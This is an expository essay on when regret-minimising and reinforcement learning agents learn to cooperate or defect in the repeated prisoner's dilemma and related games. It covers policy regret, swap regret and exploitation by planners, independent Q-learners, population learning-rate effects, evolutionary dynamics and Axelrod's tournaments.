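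So policy regret allows cooperation without requiring it. Arora and colleagues describe the outcomes that players with low policy regret can reach, which they call policy equilibria. They show that these include every outcome that players with low external regret can reach, plus some additional ones. Mutual defection is possible with either kind of low regret, while steady cooperation between two players who copy each other's last move is one of the additional outcomes.

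An agent can sometimes achieve low policy regret with an ordinary no-regret algorithm. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's method works against any co-player whose memory is limited to a known number of rounds. The agent groups the rounds into blocks longer than that memory and uses the algorithm to pick one move to play throughout each block. Against tit-for-tat, a ten-round block of cooperation earns 30 or 27, depending on what came before it, and a block of defection earns 14 or 10. Cooperation now earns more, so the learner settles on it. But if two agents both use this method with matching blocks, neither reacts to the other within a block. They face a prisoner's dilemma with every payoff multiplied by ten, and the proof applies again.

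### What no learner can guarantee

If the co-player's memory is unlimited, no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret. Against grim trigger, which defects forever once the other player defects, an agent that tries defection once can never find out what continued cooperation would have been worth.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games*, show that a player cannot achieve "no regrets" if even one player is slightly responsive. In an earlier version of the argument, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2010) find both ways of measuring regret unsatisfactory, because minimising regret that ignores reactions can lead to unrealistic behavior, while regret that counts them may be impossible to eliminate.

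Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, get a negative result even after ruling out unforgiving co-players such as grim trigger. Their partner always forgives. Whatever has happened so far, if the agent plays one action forever, its average payoff will eventually reach a level that depends only on that action. The players also have no conflict of interest. Both choose from the same N actions, and the agent gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

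In their proof, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a partner to defeat each kind of learner. If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner moves at random until the learner has very probably settled, then matches only the action that the learner was least likely to settle on. If the learner never stops experimenting, the partner works out how long it is likely to stay with its current action and starts to match that action only afterwards, so the learner nearly always switches before the matching begins. For learners that might do either, Loftin and Oliehoek use whichever partner does more damage. The learner's average payoff then falls short of the best action's by at least about ½((N − 2)/N)², where N is the number of actions. This bound is 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches ½ as N grows.

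This is an unusual worst case. The partner has to know the learner's algorithm and use that knowledge to avoid coordinating, which no partner with a stake in the outcome would do. For learners that may not settle, the partner's strategy may not even be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek propose assuming that partners adapt only in ways that make sense given their own goals. I don't think the theorem gives much reason to expect failure with ordinary partners, but it shows that willingness to forgive isn't enough to guarantee cooperation.

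### Repeated Policy Regret

In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) look for conditions under which a learner can account for its co-players' reactions and still have a guarantee. Their measure, Repeated Policy Regret, compares the agent's total payoff with what the best alternative policy would have earned if the co-players' policies had responded to it. The alternative policy can react to events and change over time, whereas Arora and colleagues (2018) compared the agent only with a single action repeated throughout.

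By this measure, mutual tit-for-tat does well. Over 100 rounds, the best alternative is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round, which earns 302 instead of 300. The regret is 2 however long the game lasts, while external regret grows by 2 each round.

Liu and colleagues prove that some restrictions are unavoidable. Suppose the agent has to guess which side of a coin its co-player will show, and the co-player always shows the side the agent is less likely to guess. The agent is wrong at least half the time. An alternative that could change freely from round to round would have guessed right every time, so regret is only a fair test if the alternative changes slowly. The alternative must also have an imperfect memory, or it could count the rounds and follow a fixed list of guesses. The co-players' memories must be imperfect too, because a co-player that never forgets can base its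 behavior for the rest of the game on the agent's first move, in a way the agent can't foresee.

The paper defines "imperfect" to mean that the influence of past events on a player's choices fades exponentially. It offers three algorithms. The first relies on a subroutine that solves hard optimisation problems, so it may be too slow to use. The second evaluates changes to the policy in only one round at a time, which makes the problem easy enough for ordinary gradient descent. The third treats the last few rounds as the state of a larger game, and requires co-players to change their policies slowly and always keep some chance of making each move.

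The guarantee for the one-round-at-a-time algorithm covers only co-players that react very weakly. With two players, its condition implies that a single move can change the co-player's chance of cooperating in the next round by at most 1/15. The co-player's cooperation is worth at most 4 points to the agent, so this change is worth at most 0.27 points, and the effects on later rounds are smaller. Defecting gains the agent at least 1 point immediately, so in the prisoner's dilemma it should defect against such a co-player even after counting every reaction. The third algorithm's conditions are looser and allow, for example, a tit-for-tat player that occasionally makes a mistake.

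The experiments use a different game, the Stag Hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hare. Each gets 1 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. Liu and colleagues ran the gradient-descent algorithm 10,000 times from random starting policies, for 100,000 steps each, with players who remembered one, two or three rounds. They report that the algorithm led the players to hunt stag together more often.

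This is weaker evidence about social dilemmas than it may seem. Hunting stag is the best reply to a stag hunter, so mutual stag hunting is an equilibrium of a single round, and learners that minimise external regret can reach it too. The difficulty is trust, since hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so more than two times in three. In the prisoner's dilemma, players are tempted to defect even when they trust each other completely. And when all players have low Repeated Policy Regret, they are guaranteed only to be close to a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, which could be mutual defection.

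### How a planner can exploit a regret minimiser

A co-player that plans ahead can also manipulate a learner that ignores reactions. The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what the planner would earn per round if it announced a strategy, possibly a randomised one, and the learner then gave its best reply. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that under mild assumptions a planner can get at least about this much from any no-regret learner. The planner plays that strategy every round, adjusted slightly to break ties, and a learner whose regret vanishes must end up giving the best reply almost always. The Stackelberg value is never lower than the planner's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the single round, so, as *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out, a planner benefits from facing a learner instead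 of another planner.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this power doesn't help the planner. The learner's best reply is to defect whatever the planner announces, so the Stackelberg value is 1. The learner ignores how the planner responds to its moves, so the planner can't teach it to cooperate or use extortion (making cooperation the learner's best reply while taking the larger share).

With three or more actions, a planner can sometimes get much more than the Stackelberg value. The vulnerable learners are those that follow average past payoffs, rarely choosing an action whose tally has fallen well behind another's. Researchers call them mean-based, and exponential weights is one. Hartline works through a game of the following kind, with the planner's payoff first in each cell:

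| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner would like to play Down while the learner plays Right. But if it announced Down with a probability above one half, the learner would choose Middle, and with Down at one half or less, Right earns the planner nothing on average. Its Stackelberg value is 0. Over 200 rounds against a learner that picks the action with the highest tally, it can do better by changing its play halfway:

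| Rounds | Planner | Learner | Planner earns | Learner's tallies at the end (Left, Middle, Right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | Up | Left | 0 | 10, −100, 0 |
| 101–110 | Down | Left | 0 | 0, −90, 0 |
| 111–200 | Down | Right | 180 | −90, 0, 0 |

The planner spends the first half driving down Middle's tally. In the second half, Middle is the learner's best action in every round, but its tally doesn't recover until the end. The planner averages 0.9 a round. The learner earns 0 in total, the same as the best single action would have earned, so its external regret is zero.

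Swap regret exposes the mistake. It measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, separately for each action:

S(T) = max over f of Σ u(f(aₜ), bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where f is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action. In the 90 rounds in which the learner played Right, Middle would have earned 1 every time, so its swap regret is 90. A learner with no swap regret in effect keeps a separate set of tallies for the rounds in which it plays each action. After switching to Right it would start afresh, and Middle would look better at once.

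Deng and colleagues prove that no planner can get more than the Stackelberg value, on average and in the long run, from a learner with no swap regret. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the planner's moves average out to some mixed strategy, and Right must be nearly a best reply to it, or the learner would have swap regret. The planner therefore earns no more in those rounds than it could have by announcing that mixed strategy. The same is true for each of the learner's other actions. When the learner has only two actions, no external regret already implies no swap regret, so manipulation of this kind never works in the prisoner's dilemma.

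Minimising swap regret protects an agent from exploitation but doesn't make it more cooperative. Swap regret is also calculated with the co-player's moves held fixed, and it is never smaller than external regret, so the defection proof applies to agents that minimise swap regret too.

Exploitation also has practical limits. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the planner gets less than the Stackelberg value. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan within a certain fixed loss per round of the best one against a mean-based learner, even with full knowledge of the learner's rule and payoffs. A planner without that knowledge may need a number of rounds exponential in its number of actions to find a near-optimal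 strategy to announce. But Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, show that in a large class of games an accurate simulator of the learner reduces this to a polynomial number. A learner is therefore easier to exploit if others can copy and run its software.

### Choosing among whole strategies

The defection proof assumes that the learner chooses a move in each round. Suppose instead that it chooses a strategy for a whole game of ten rounds, and that each new game starts with a clean slate. If the choice is between tit-for-tat and always-defect, its payoffs per game are:

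| Learner's strategy | Co-player plays tit-for-tat | Co-player plays always-defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 10 |

The formula for external regret is the same as before, but a is now a strategy. The learner holds fixed the co-player's choice of strategy in each game, including any retaliation that strategy involves. Always-defect no longer dominates, and two learners that play tit-for-tat in every game have no regret. If both start by choosing at random, tit-for-tat earns 19.5 on average and always-defect earns 12, so tit-for-tat is ahead in both tallies from the start.

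The result depends on which strategies are available. If they also include tit-for-tat with a defection in round ten, that strategy earns 32 against tit-for-tat, and cooperation can start to unravel backwards from the known last round. Ending each game at random removes this particular incentive to defect.

Real co-players may also remember earlier games. Loftin and Oliehoek discuss the strategic experts algorithm, which handles this case by trying each strategy over longer and longer stretches and comparing the average payoffs. It has no regret, even when regret takes the co-player's reactions into account, if the co-player is "flexible". This means that a long enough trial of a strategy gives a good estimate of its long-run payoff whatever happened before, and that the length needed doesn't depend on the history. Grim trigger fails this condition because one early defection changes the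 result of every later trial. Fictitious play, which gives the best reply to the average of the other player's past moves, also fails it. In a coordination game, an agent that has chosen one action for 1,000 rounds must choose the other for about 1,000 more before a co-player using fictitious play follows it, and any shorter trial makes the new action look worthless.

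## Reinforcement learners that treat other agents as part of the environment

A reinforcement learner that picks a move every round, instead of a strategy for a whole game, can also learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat if it remembers the previous round and gets credit for later rewards. But two such learners trained against each other usually end up defecting.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies two independent learners. Each agent learns by trial and error to increase its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment, an assumption made to keep learning tractable. Neither agent reasons about how the other learns, and each agent's learning affects the other's only by gradually changing what the other experiences.

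Much of this work uses Q-learning. Write Q(s, a) for the learner's estimate of what move a is worth in situation s, where the situation is the pair of moves from the last round. After each round the learner corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward the learner just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over its possible next moves a′, and α is the learning rate. The term with δ accounts for retaliation. If defecting leads to situations in which the co-player defects, those situations are worth less, so the learner's estimate for defecting falls. The rule therefore allows reciprocity, but a new co-player gives the learner nothing to reciprocate.

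### The start of training

An untrained agent cooperates about half the time whatever its co-player does, so defecting against it earns an average of 3 points a round and cooperating earns 1.5. A single cooperative move loses 1.5 points on average and has no effect on later rounds. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the learner's estimate approaches 30 for defecting and 28.5 for cooperating. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues note in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) that when play is completely random, always-defect is the only policy that Q-learning can settle on.

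Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how strongly the co-player reacts to the agent's moves. Suppose the co-player copies the agent's last move with probability m and does the opposite otherwise. An agent that has been cooperating and defects once gains 1 + m points on average. In the next round, the co-player is less likely to cooperate, so the agent loses 0.9 × 3 × (2m − 1) points on average.

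| Chance that the co-player copies the agent's last move | Gain from defecting once | Cost in the next round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (untrained) | 1.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.70 | 1.08 |
| 84% | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 100% (tit-for-tat) | 2.00 | 2.70 |

Steady cooperation is the best reply only if the co-player copies the agent at least 84% of the time. If the co-player reacts only a little to what the agent does, the agent still learns to defect.

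Being the first to react is also a disadvantage. Against an untrained co-player, an agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates half the time and averages 2.25 a round, compared with 3 for always-defect. Its retaliation would help it later, after the co-player had learned that defecting provokes it, but an independent learner's updates don't account for its effect on what the co-player learns. Both agents therefore learn to defect before either has learned to react.

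### A moving target

The learner has to revise its estimates again as its co-player learns to defect. Defecting in every round was worth 30 points against the untrained co-player but is worth 10 against one that always defects. Researchers call an environment that changes in this way non-stationary. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the best policy no longer applies, because it assumes that the environment reacts in the same way throughout training. If the learner starts to cooperate more just as its co-player is learning to defect, its rewards fall, and it may wrongly attribute the fall to its own cooperation.

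Whether non-stationarity favors defection depends on how the co-player changes. As the value of defecting drops from 30 to 10, the value of cooperating drops from 28.5 to 9, so defecting remains the better choice throughout. If the co-player were instead becoming more reciprocal, cooperating would eventually be better.

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained Q-learners against either tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy, or another Q-learner. The learners differed in how many past rounds they saw, how long they kept experimenting, and whether they stored their estimates in a table or a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier rounds. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had difficulty against another learner, although those with longer histories, tables and longer periods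 of experimentation did best.

Sandholm and Crites attribute the failure to cooperate both to the other learner's changing policy and to its starting without a policy designed to encourage cooperation. Their comparison with tit-for-tat can't separate these explanations, because tit-for-tat both stays the same and reciprocates.

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained selfish learners on Coins, a game in which two players move around a small board where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's color, the other player loses 2. In 100 training runs, two selfish learners played each other and ended up grabbing every coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained new selfish learners against a "teacher" whose policy never changed. The learners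 grabbed every coin when the teacher always cooperated or always defected, but they learned to leave its coins alone when it reciprocated.

The environment was stationary with all three teachers, so a stationary environment isn't enough for cooperation; the co-player also has to reciprocate. The reciprocating teacher kept a running total of what its partner had gained by taking the wrong coins. Once the total passed a threshold, the teacher defected long enough to make taking those coins unprofitable, then returned to cooperation. In a tournament, always cooperating with this teacher earned 65 points on average, while always defecting earned 32.

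Two learners can also take turns training, so that each learns against a policy that isn't changing. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) analyses this alternating training. A patient learner facing grim trigger then learns to play grim trigger itself, so the result depends on the policy the learner faces.

### Basins of attraction

The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting points from which training leads to it. Even when always-defect and grim trigger are both equilibria, nearly all starting points may lie in the basin of always-defect.

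Lerer and Peysakhovich illustrate this in an appendix with policy gradient learners, which directly adjust the probability of each move to raise expected reward. The learners used memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the last round. These include tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator received w, and the cooperator received −1.5w. Each game began as if both players had just cooperated, and continued after each round with probability 0.95. With that probability, grim trigger can sustain cooperation for any w up to 20. But the learners cooperated reliably only when w was so low that the game was no longer a social dilemma.

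This design favors cooperation less than it appears to, because raising the temptation to defect also raises the penalty for being exploited. At w = 2, an agent facing an untrained co-player averages −1 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, use a simpler dilemma in which the size of the basins can be estimated. A cooperator gives up c so that its co-player gains b, and b is twice c in most of their simulations. A player's strategy consists of two probabilities: p, the chance that it cooperates after its co-player cooperated, and q, the chance that it cooperates after its co-player defected. Wolfe and Plotkin call p reciprocity and q forgiveness. The difference p − q measures how strongly the player reacts. If an agent cooperates in 100 more rounds, its co-player cooperates in about 100 × (p − q)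 more, where p and q are the co-player's. The agent loses c and gains b(p − q) for each extra act of cooperation, so it comes out ahead only if the co-player's p − q is greater than c/b, which is one half when b is twice c.

If a player starts with random values of p and q, the probability that p − q is above one half is 1/8. The probability that this is true of both players in a pair is 1/64, or 1.6%. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 pairs that started at random and followed their payoff gradients with a little noise. By step 1,240, 98.9% of the pairs were cooperating less than 5% of the time, and the other 1.1% were cooperating almost always. The 1.6% estimate is rough because p and q change during training, but it explains why cooperation was so rare.

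### When cooperating is a skill

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting are equally easy to carry out. Leibo and colleagues studied games in which agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect. They used deep Q-networks, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Each agent saw an image of its surroundings and could move, turn, stand still or fire a beam.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent that is hit twice by the other's beam disappears for a while. Firing earns no points directly, so it benefits an agent only by leaving it alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps and varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed away. Agents rarely fired when apples were plentiful. They fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer.

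In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves learned to hunt together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when a wolf could share in it from further away. Some pairs met up before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Leibo and colleagues identified the dilemmas in these games by matching aggressive and peaceful policies against each other and recording the average scores in a payoff table. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced both prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. Cooperation in a stag hunt needs only trust, so joint hunting in Wolfpack is weaker evidence that independent learners can overcome a dilemma.

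Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the extra capacity helps agents learn the harder behavior in each game. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Greater capacity can therefore make learners more or less cooperative, depending on which behavior is harder.

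Giving future rewards more weight led to more defection in both games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience can instead support cooperation, because it makes the threat of retaliation more effective. But in Gathering, patience makes firing more attractive, because the extra apples come later. The agents also could do little to retaliate for earlier attacks, because they chose their actions from the current image alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich likewise note that agents in Coins can't sustain cooperation if they see only the current screen, which contains no record of how the other agent has behaved.

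*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary of the work, describes the trained agents as an approximation to the rational agent of economics. That seems too generous, because a rational agent would remember who had attacked it and consider how others would respond. The paper itself calls ignoring the other agent's learning a kind of bounded rationality.

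### Learners in a population

Wolfe and Plotkin's main result concerns a population of 2,500 agents that start with random strategies. At each step, every agent plays all the others and then changes its p and q in the direction that most increases its average payoff against their current strategies. It treats those strategies as fixed and doesn't consider how the other agents will change in response.

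When every agent learned at a rate of 0.2, the whole population ended up defecting. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that always returns cooperation and forgives some defections (here about half). Payoffs were then close to the highest possible.

At the start, the average p − q in the population is 0, so defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating, and all the agents lower both probabilities. Fast learners soon defect almost always. Slow learners then face defection in most rounds, so forgiving it (q) lowers their payoff a lot, while returning cooperation (p) hardly lowers it because they rarely get the chance. In a population made up entirely of defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners can therefore become unforgiving while staying highly reciprocal.

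Eventually none of the agents forgive. But they still make occasional mistakes, and when two highly reciprocal agents meet, one accidental act of cooperation can start a long run of mutual cooperation. These runs reward reciprocity, and if there are enough highly reciprocal agents, the rest begin to raise their p as well, and forgiveness then recovers. When all the agents learn at the same rate, this recovery never starts, because the most reciprocal agents lose too much of their reciprocity during the decline.

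Two further simulations confirm that the outcome depends on which strategies survive this decline. In one, Wolfe and Plotkin waited until the population with varied rates had become unforgiving, then gave all its agents the same low rate. The population still went on to cooperate. In the other, they waited until the population with equal rates had reached the same stage, then varied its rates, and it still ended up defecting.

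Like varying the learning rates, adding noise to the updates of a large population with equal rates led to cooperation, though isolated pairs still failed to cooperate. If the benefit of cooperation is too small relative to its cost, the population defects however much the rates vary. Results were mixed in groups of 10 agents, but in groups of 1,000 nearly every run with the same settings ended the same way.

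The random start matters even more, because differences in learning rates preserve reciprocity that already exists. A random start includes some agents that are already close to tit-for-tat, whereas untrained neural networks are more likely to begin near p = q = 0.5. Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas imply that if the whole population started there, with b twice c, it would end up defecting whatever its learning rates. No agent would gain from cooperating more unless some agent's p − q exceeded one half. Since p starts at one half and can only fall until then, p − q never gets that high.

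### Is the objective to blame?

The two populations had the same objective but ended up in opposite states. This supports the rival explanation that independent learners defect because of how they start and explore, not because they treat other agents as part of the environment.

Bertrand and colleagues give a theoretical case. Their Q-learners begin by always defecting, but with an optimistic estimate of what cooperating after mutual defection would bring. As the learners keep defecting, their estimate for defection falls below the optimistic one, and they try cooperation. From there they move to win-stay, lose-shift and cooperate in every round. (The proof doesn't cover payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which win-stay, lose-shift isn't an equilibrium.)

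But both players in this proof use the same table of estimates, so when one's preferred action changes, the other's does too. With separate tables, the first to try cooperating could easily be exploited and go back to defecting. The proof shows that optimism can be enough to produce cooperation when a learner plays against itself, which is a much easier case than two learners that start out different. Some studies of pricing algorithms do find cooperation between separate Q-learners.

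Other experiments also suggest that cooperation depends on the details of training. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which pairs learners with different exploration schedules, found that results depend heavily on the exploration rate and that an agent might take a very long time to learn to cooperate. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011) found that Q-learners cooperated more with a high learning rate, a low discount factor and a suitable exploration schedule.

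They also replaced the game's payoffs with internal rewards found by an evolutionary search, which were 3.81 for exploiting the other player, 1.76 for mutual cooperation, −44.82 for mutual defection and −46.32 for being exploited. These rewards keep the order of a prisoner's dilemma, and defection is still the better move against an untrained co-player, but the change made cooperation more common. This is probably because mutual defection now yields far less than a learner's initial estimates, which start near zero, so the learner keeps trying something else. Those estimates would then be optimistic in the same way as in Bertrand and colleagues' proof.

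An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the learners' objective and starting policies independently. Some pairs would count only their payoff against the co-player's current policy. Others, with the same starting policies and method of exploration, would also count how the co-player will learn from them. If the starting policies cause the defection, untrained pairs should defect under both objectives, and pairs that start as reciprocators should cooperate under both. If the objective causes it, untrained pairs should cooperate when they count the co-player's learning.

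The evidence suggests that the starting point and the learning objective both affect whether agents cooperate. Independent learners can cooperate from a favorable start, so their objective doesn't guarantee defection. But learning-aware methods such as LOLA can reach cooperation from an ordinary untrained start, which suggests that the independent learners' objective makes it harder for them to learn to stop defecting.

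Independent learners may also lose cooperation after reaching it, since they have no reason to stay ready to retaliate. Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by starting populations at generous tit-for-tat and disturbing them. When they raised every agent's forgiveness by one part in a million, a population with equal learning rates collapsed into defection. They then applied larger, random disturbances in 500 simulations with equal learning rates and 500 with varied rates. Every agent returned to full reciprocity when the rates varied, and none did when they were equal.

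## How selection can spread or destroy cooperation

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents improved their own policies as they played. In an evolutionary model, each agent keeps the same policy for as long as it lasts, and policies with higher payoffs spread. The agents don't need to predict retaliation, or even know that they have co-players, because selection acts on a policy's total payoff, which already includes the effects of the co-players' responses.

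Selection therefore doesn't hold the co-players' moves fixed, but it still favors whichever policy does well against the policies that are common now, even if the spread of that policy later ruins the population.

### Invading a population of defectors

The standard model of selection is replicator dynamics, which describes an infinitely large population. If policy i has a share xᵢ of the population and an average payoff of fᵢ, and the average payoff of the whole population is f̄, then

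dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A policy's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. Suppose that a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, pairs meet at random and δ is 0.9. The average payoffs are

tit-for-tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x
always-defect: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x.

Tit-for-tat earns more than always-defect when it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 5.9%. If it starts at 10%, it earns 11.1 against 10.4 for always-defect and spreads until no defectors are left. If it starts at 5%, it earns 10.05 against 10.2 and dies out. A reasoning player needs the same level of trust, 1 in 17, before it risks cooperating. In general, the threshold is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), which is one half at δ = 0.6 and about 0.5% at δ = 0.99.

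Tit-for-tat can spread from a smaller share if its players meet each other more often than they would by chance. When they are very rare, they need to meet each other in only 1 in 21 of their meetings, since 30/21 + 9 × 20/21 = 10.

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes the Moran process, a model of finite populations in which luck matters as well as payoff. Each step picks one agent to copy, with a probability that rises with its payoff. The copy replaces an agent picked at random and is occasionally a mutant with a different policy. In a population of N agents, the descendants of a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage have a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. Selection favors a mutant if that chance is higher than 1/N.

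*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) uses a formula for the case in which payoffs have only a slight effect on which agents reproduce. With the totals above, the formula implies that selection favors a single tit-for-tat player among defectors in any population of four or more. One player in 100 is well below the 1/17 threshold and so starts at a disadvantage, but that disadvantage is small, and if luck carries the player's descendants past the threshold, their advantage soon becomes much larger. Most such mutants still fail. In an example from *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, which uses a different game, a single tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors takes over with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant.

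### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod compared the total payoffs of whole policies before most of this theory existed. Around 1980 he invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and had each of the 14 entries play all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, each match lasted 200 rounds and Axelrod repeated the tournament five times. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won.

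Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. The 63 programs in the second tournament had no information about how long their matches would last, and tit-for-tat won again. He thought it won because it is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, forgives, doesn't try to outscore its co-player and is easy to understand. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out that tit-for-tat can't outscore its co-player in any match. It won because both players scored well in many of its matches.

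Axelrod also ran an evolutionary version of his tournament, in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank with its score. Tit-for-tat again did best. One program that had finished eighth in the second tournament by exploiting weaker entries also did well at first, but it declined once those entries had died out.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions, and a more elaborate strategy similar to it, by Otto Borufsen, won 31%. With different random numbers, Axelrod might have announced another winner.

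The field also suited tit-for-tat. Many entrants knew it had won the first tournament and designed programs to get along with it. The programs cooperated in 75% of their moves. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, in 16th place. Most of the programs above it had been trained by computer search, and they cooperated with each other while exploiting weaker programs. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies, and no strategy did well in all of them.

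### Making and forgiving mistakes

Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1% chance of being flipped, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake changes the pattern. In a very long game, however rare the mistakes are, they spend equal time in each cell of the payoff table and average 2.25 points a round instead of 3.

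Generous tit-for-tat ends such feuds by sometimes cooperating after a defection. But if it forgives too often, a co-player can exploit it. Suppose it forgives with probability q and its co-player is very patient. A co-player that defects once gains 2 immediately. In the next round it loses 3 if its defection isn't forgiven, for an expected loss of 3(1 − q). The co-player therefore doesn't benefit from defecting as long as q is at most 1/3.

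In 1993 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed win-stay, lose-shift as a better policy than tit-for-tat. A player using it repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. That player gets 5 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both now get 1, so both return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

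Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by mistake, it gets a payoff of 5 and keeps defecting. This helps to keep cooperation stable, because it prevents unconditional cooperators from building up in the population and allowing defectors to spread.

Its weakness is that it cooperates every other round with players who always defect, scoring 0 and 1 in turn while they score 5 and 1. It therefore can't invade a population of defectors by itself and usually needs a tougher policy, such as tit-for-tat, to reduce their numbers first.

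### Why cooperation comes and goes

A policy A is evolutionarily stable if selection removes any rare mutant B. The payoff π(A, B) is what A earns against B. For every B, either A earns more than B against A, so that π(A, A) > π(B, A), or they earn the same against A and A earns more against B, so that π(A, A) = π(B, A) and π(A, B) > π(B, B).

*No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) showed that no policy without randomness meets this standard. If nobody makes mistakes, two copies of such a policy always produce the same history. A mutant that behaves differently only after some other history earns the same as the original, whether its opponent is the original or another mutant, so neither inequality holds.

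Such a mutant looks harmless, but its share can grow by chance until some third policy can invade. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion. They give two examples, which at δ = 0.9 work out as follows:

| Established policy | Policy that drifts in | Policy that can then invade | Share the drifting policy must exceed |
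| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | 44% |
| Always-defect | Tit-for-tat that starts by defecting | Tit-for-tat that cooperates in the first two rounds | 10% |

In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else. A lone defector scores 14 against each tit-for-tat player and 50 against each unconditional cooperator. If unconditional cooperators make up a share y of the population, the defector averages 14 + 36y, which is more than the other players' 30 once y is above 44%.

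Defection can collapse in a similar way. A tit-for-tat player that starts by defecting behaves exactly like a defector as long as it meets only defectors and its own kind. But if a co-player cooperates in the first two rounds, the two cooperate for the rest of the game. Compared with a player that always defects, this co-player scores 1.9 points less against always-defect and 17 points more against the tit-for-tat player. It can therefore invade once about a tenth of the population plays this form of tit-for-tat.

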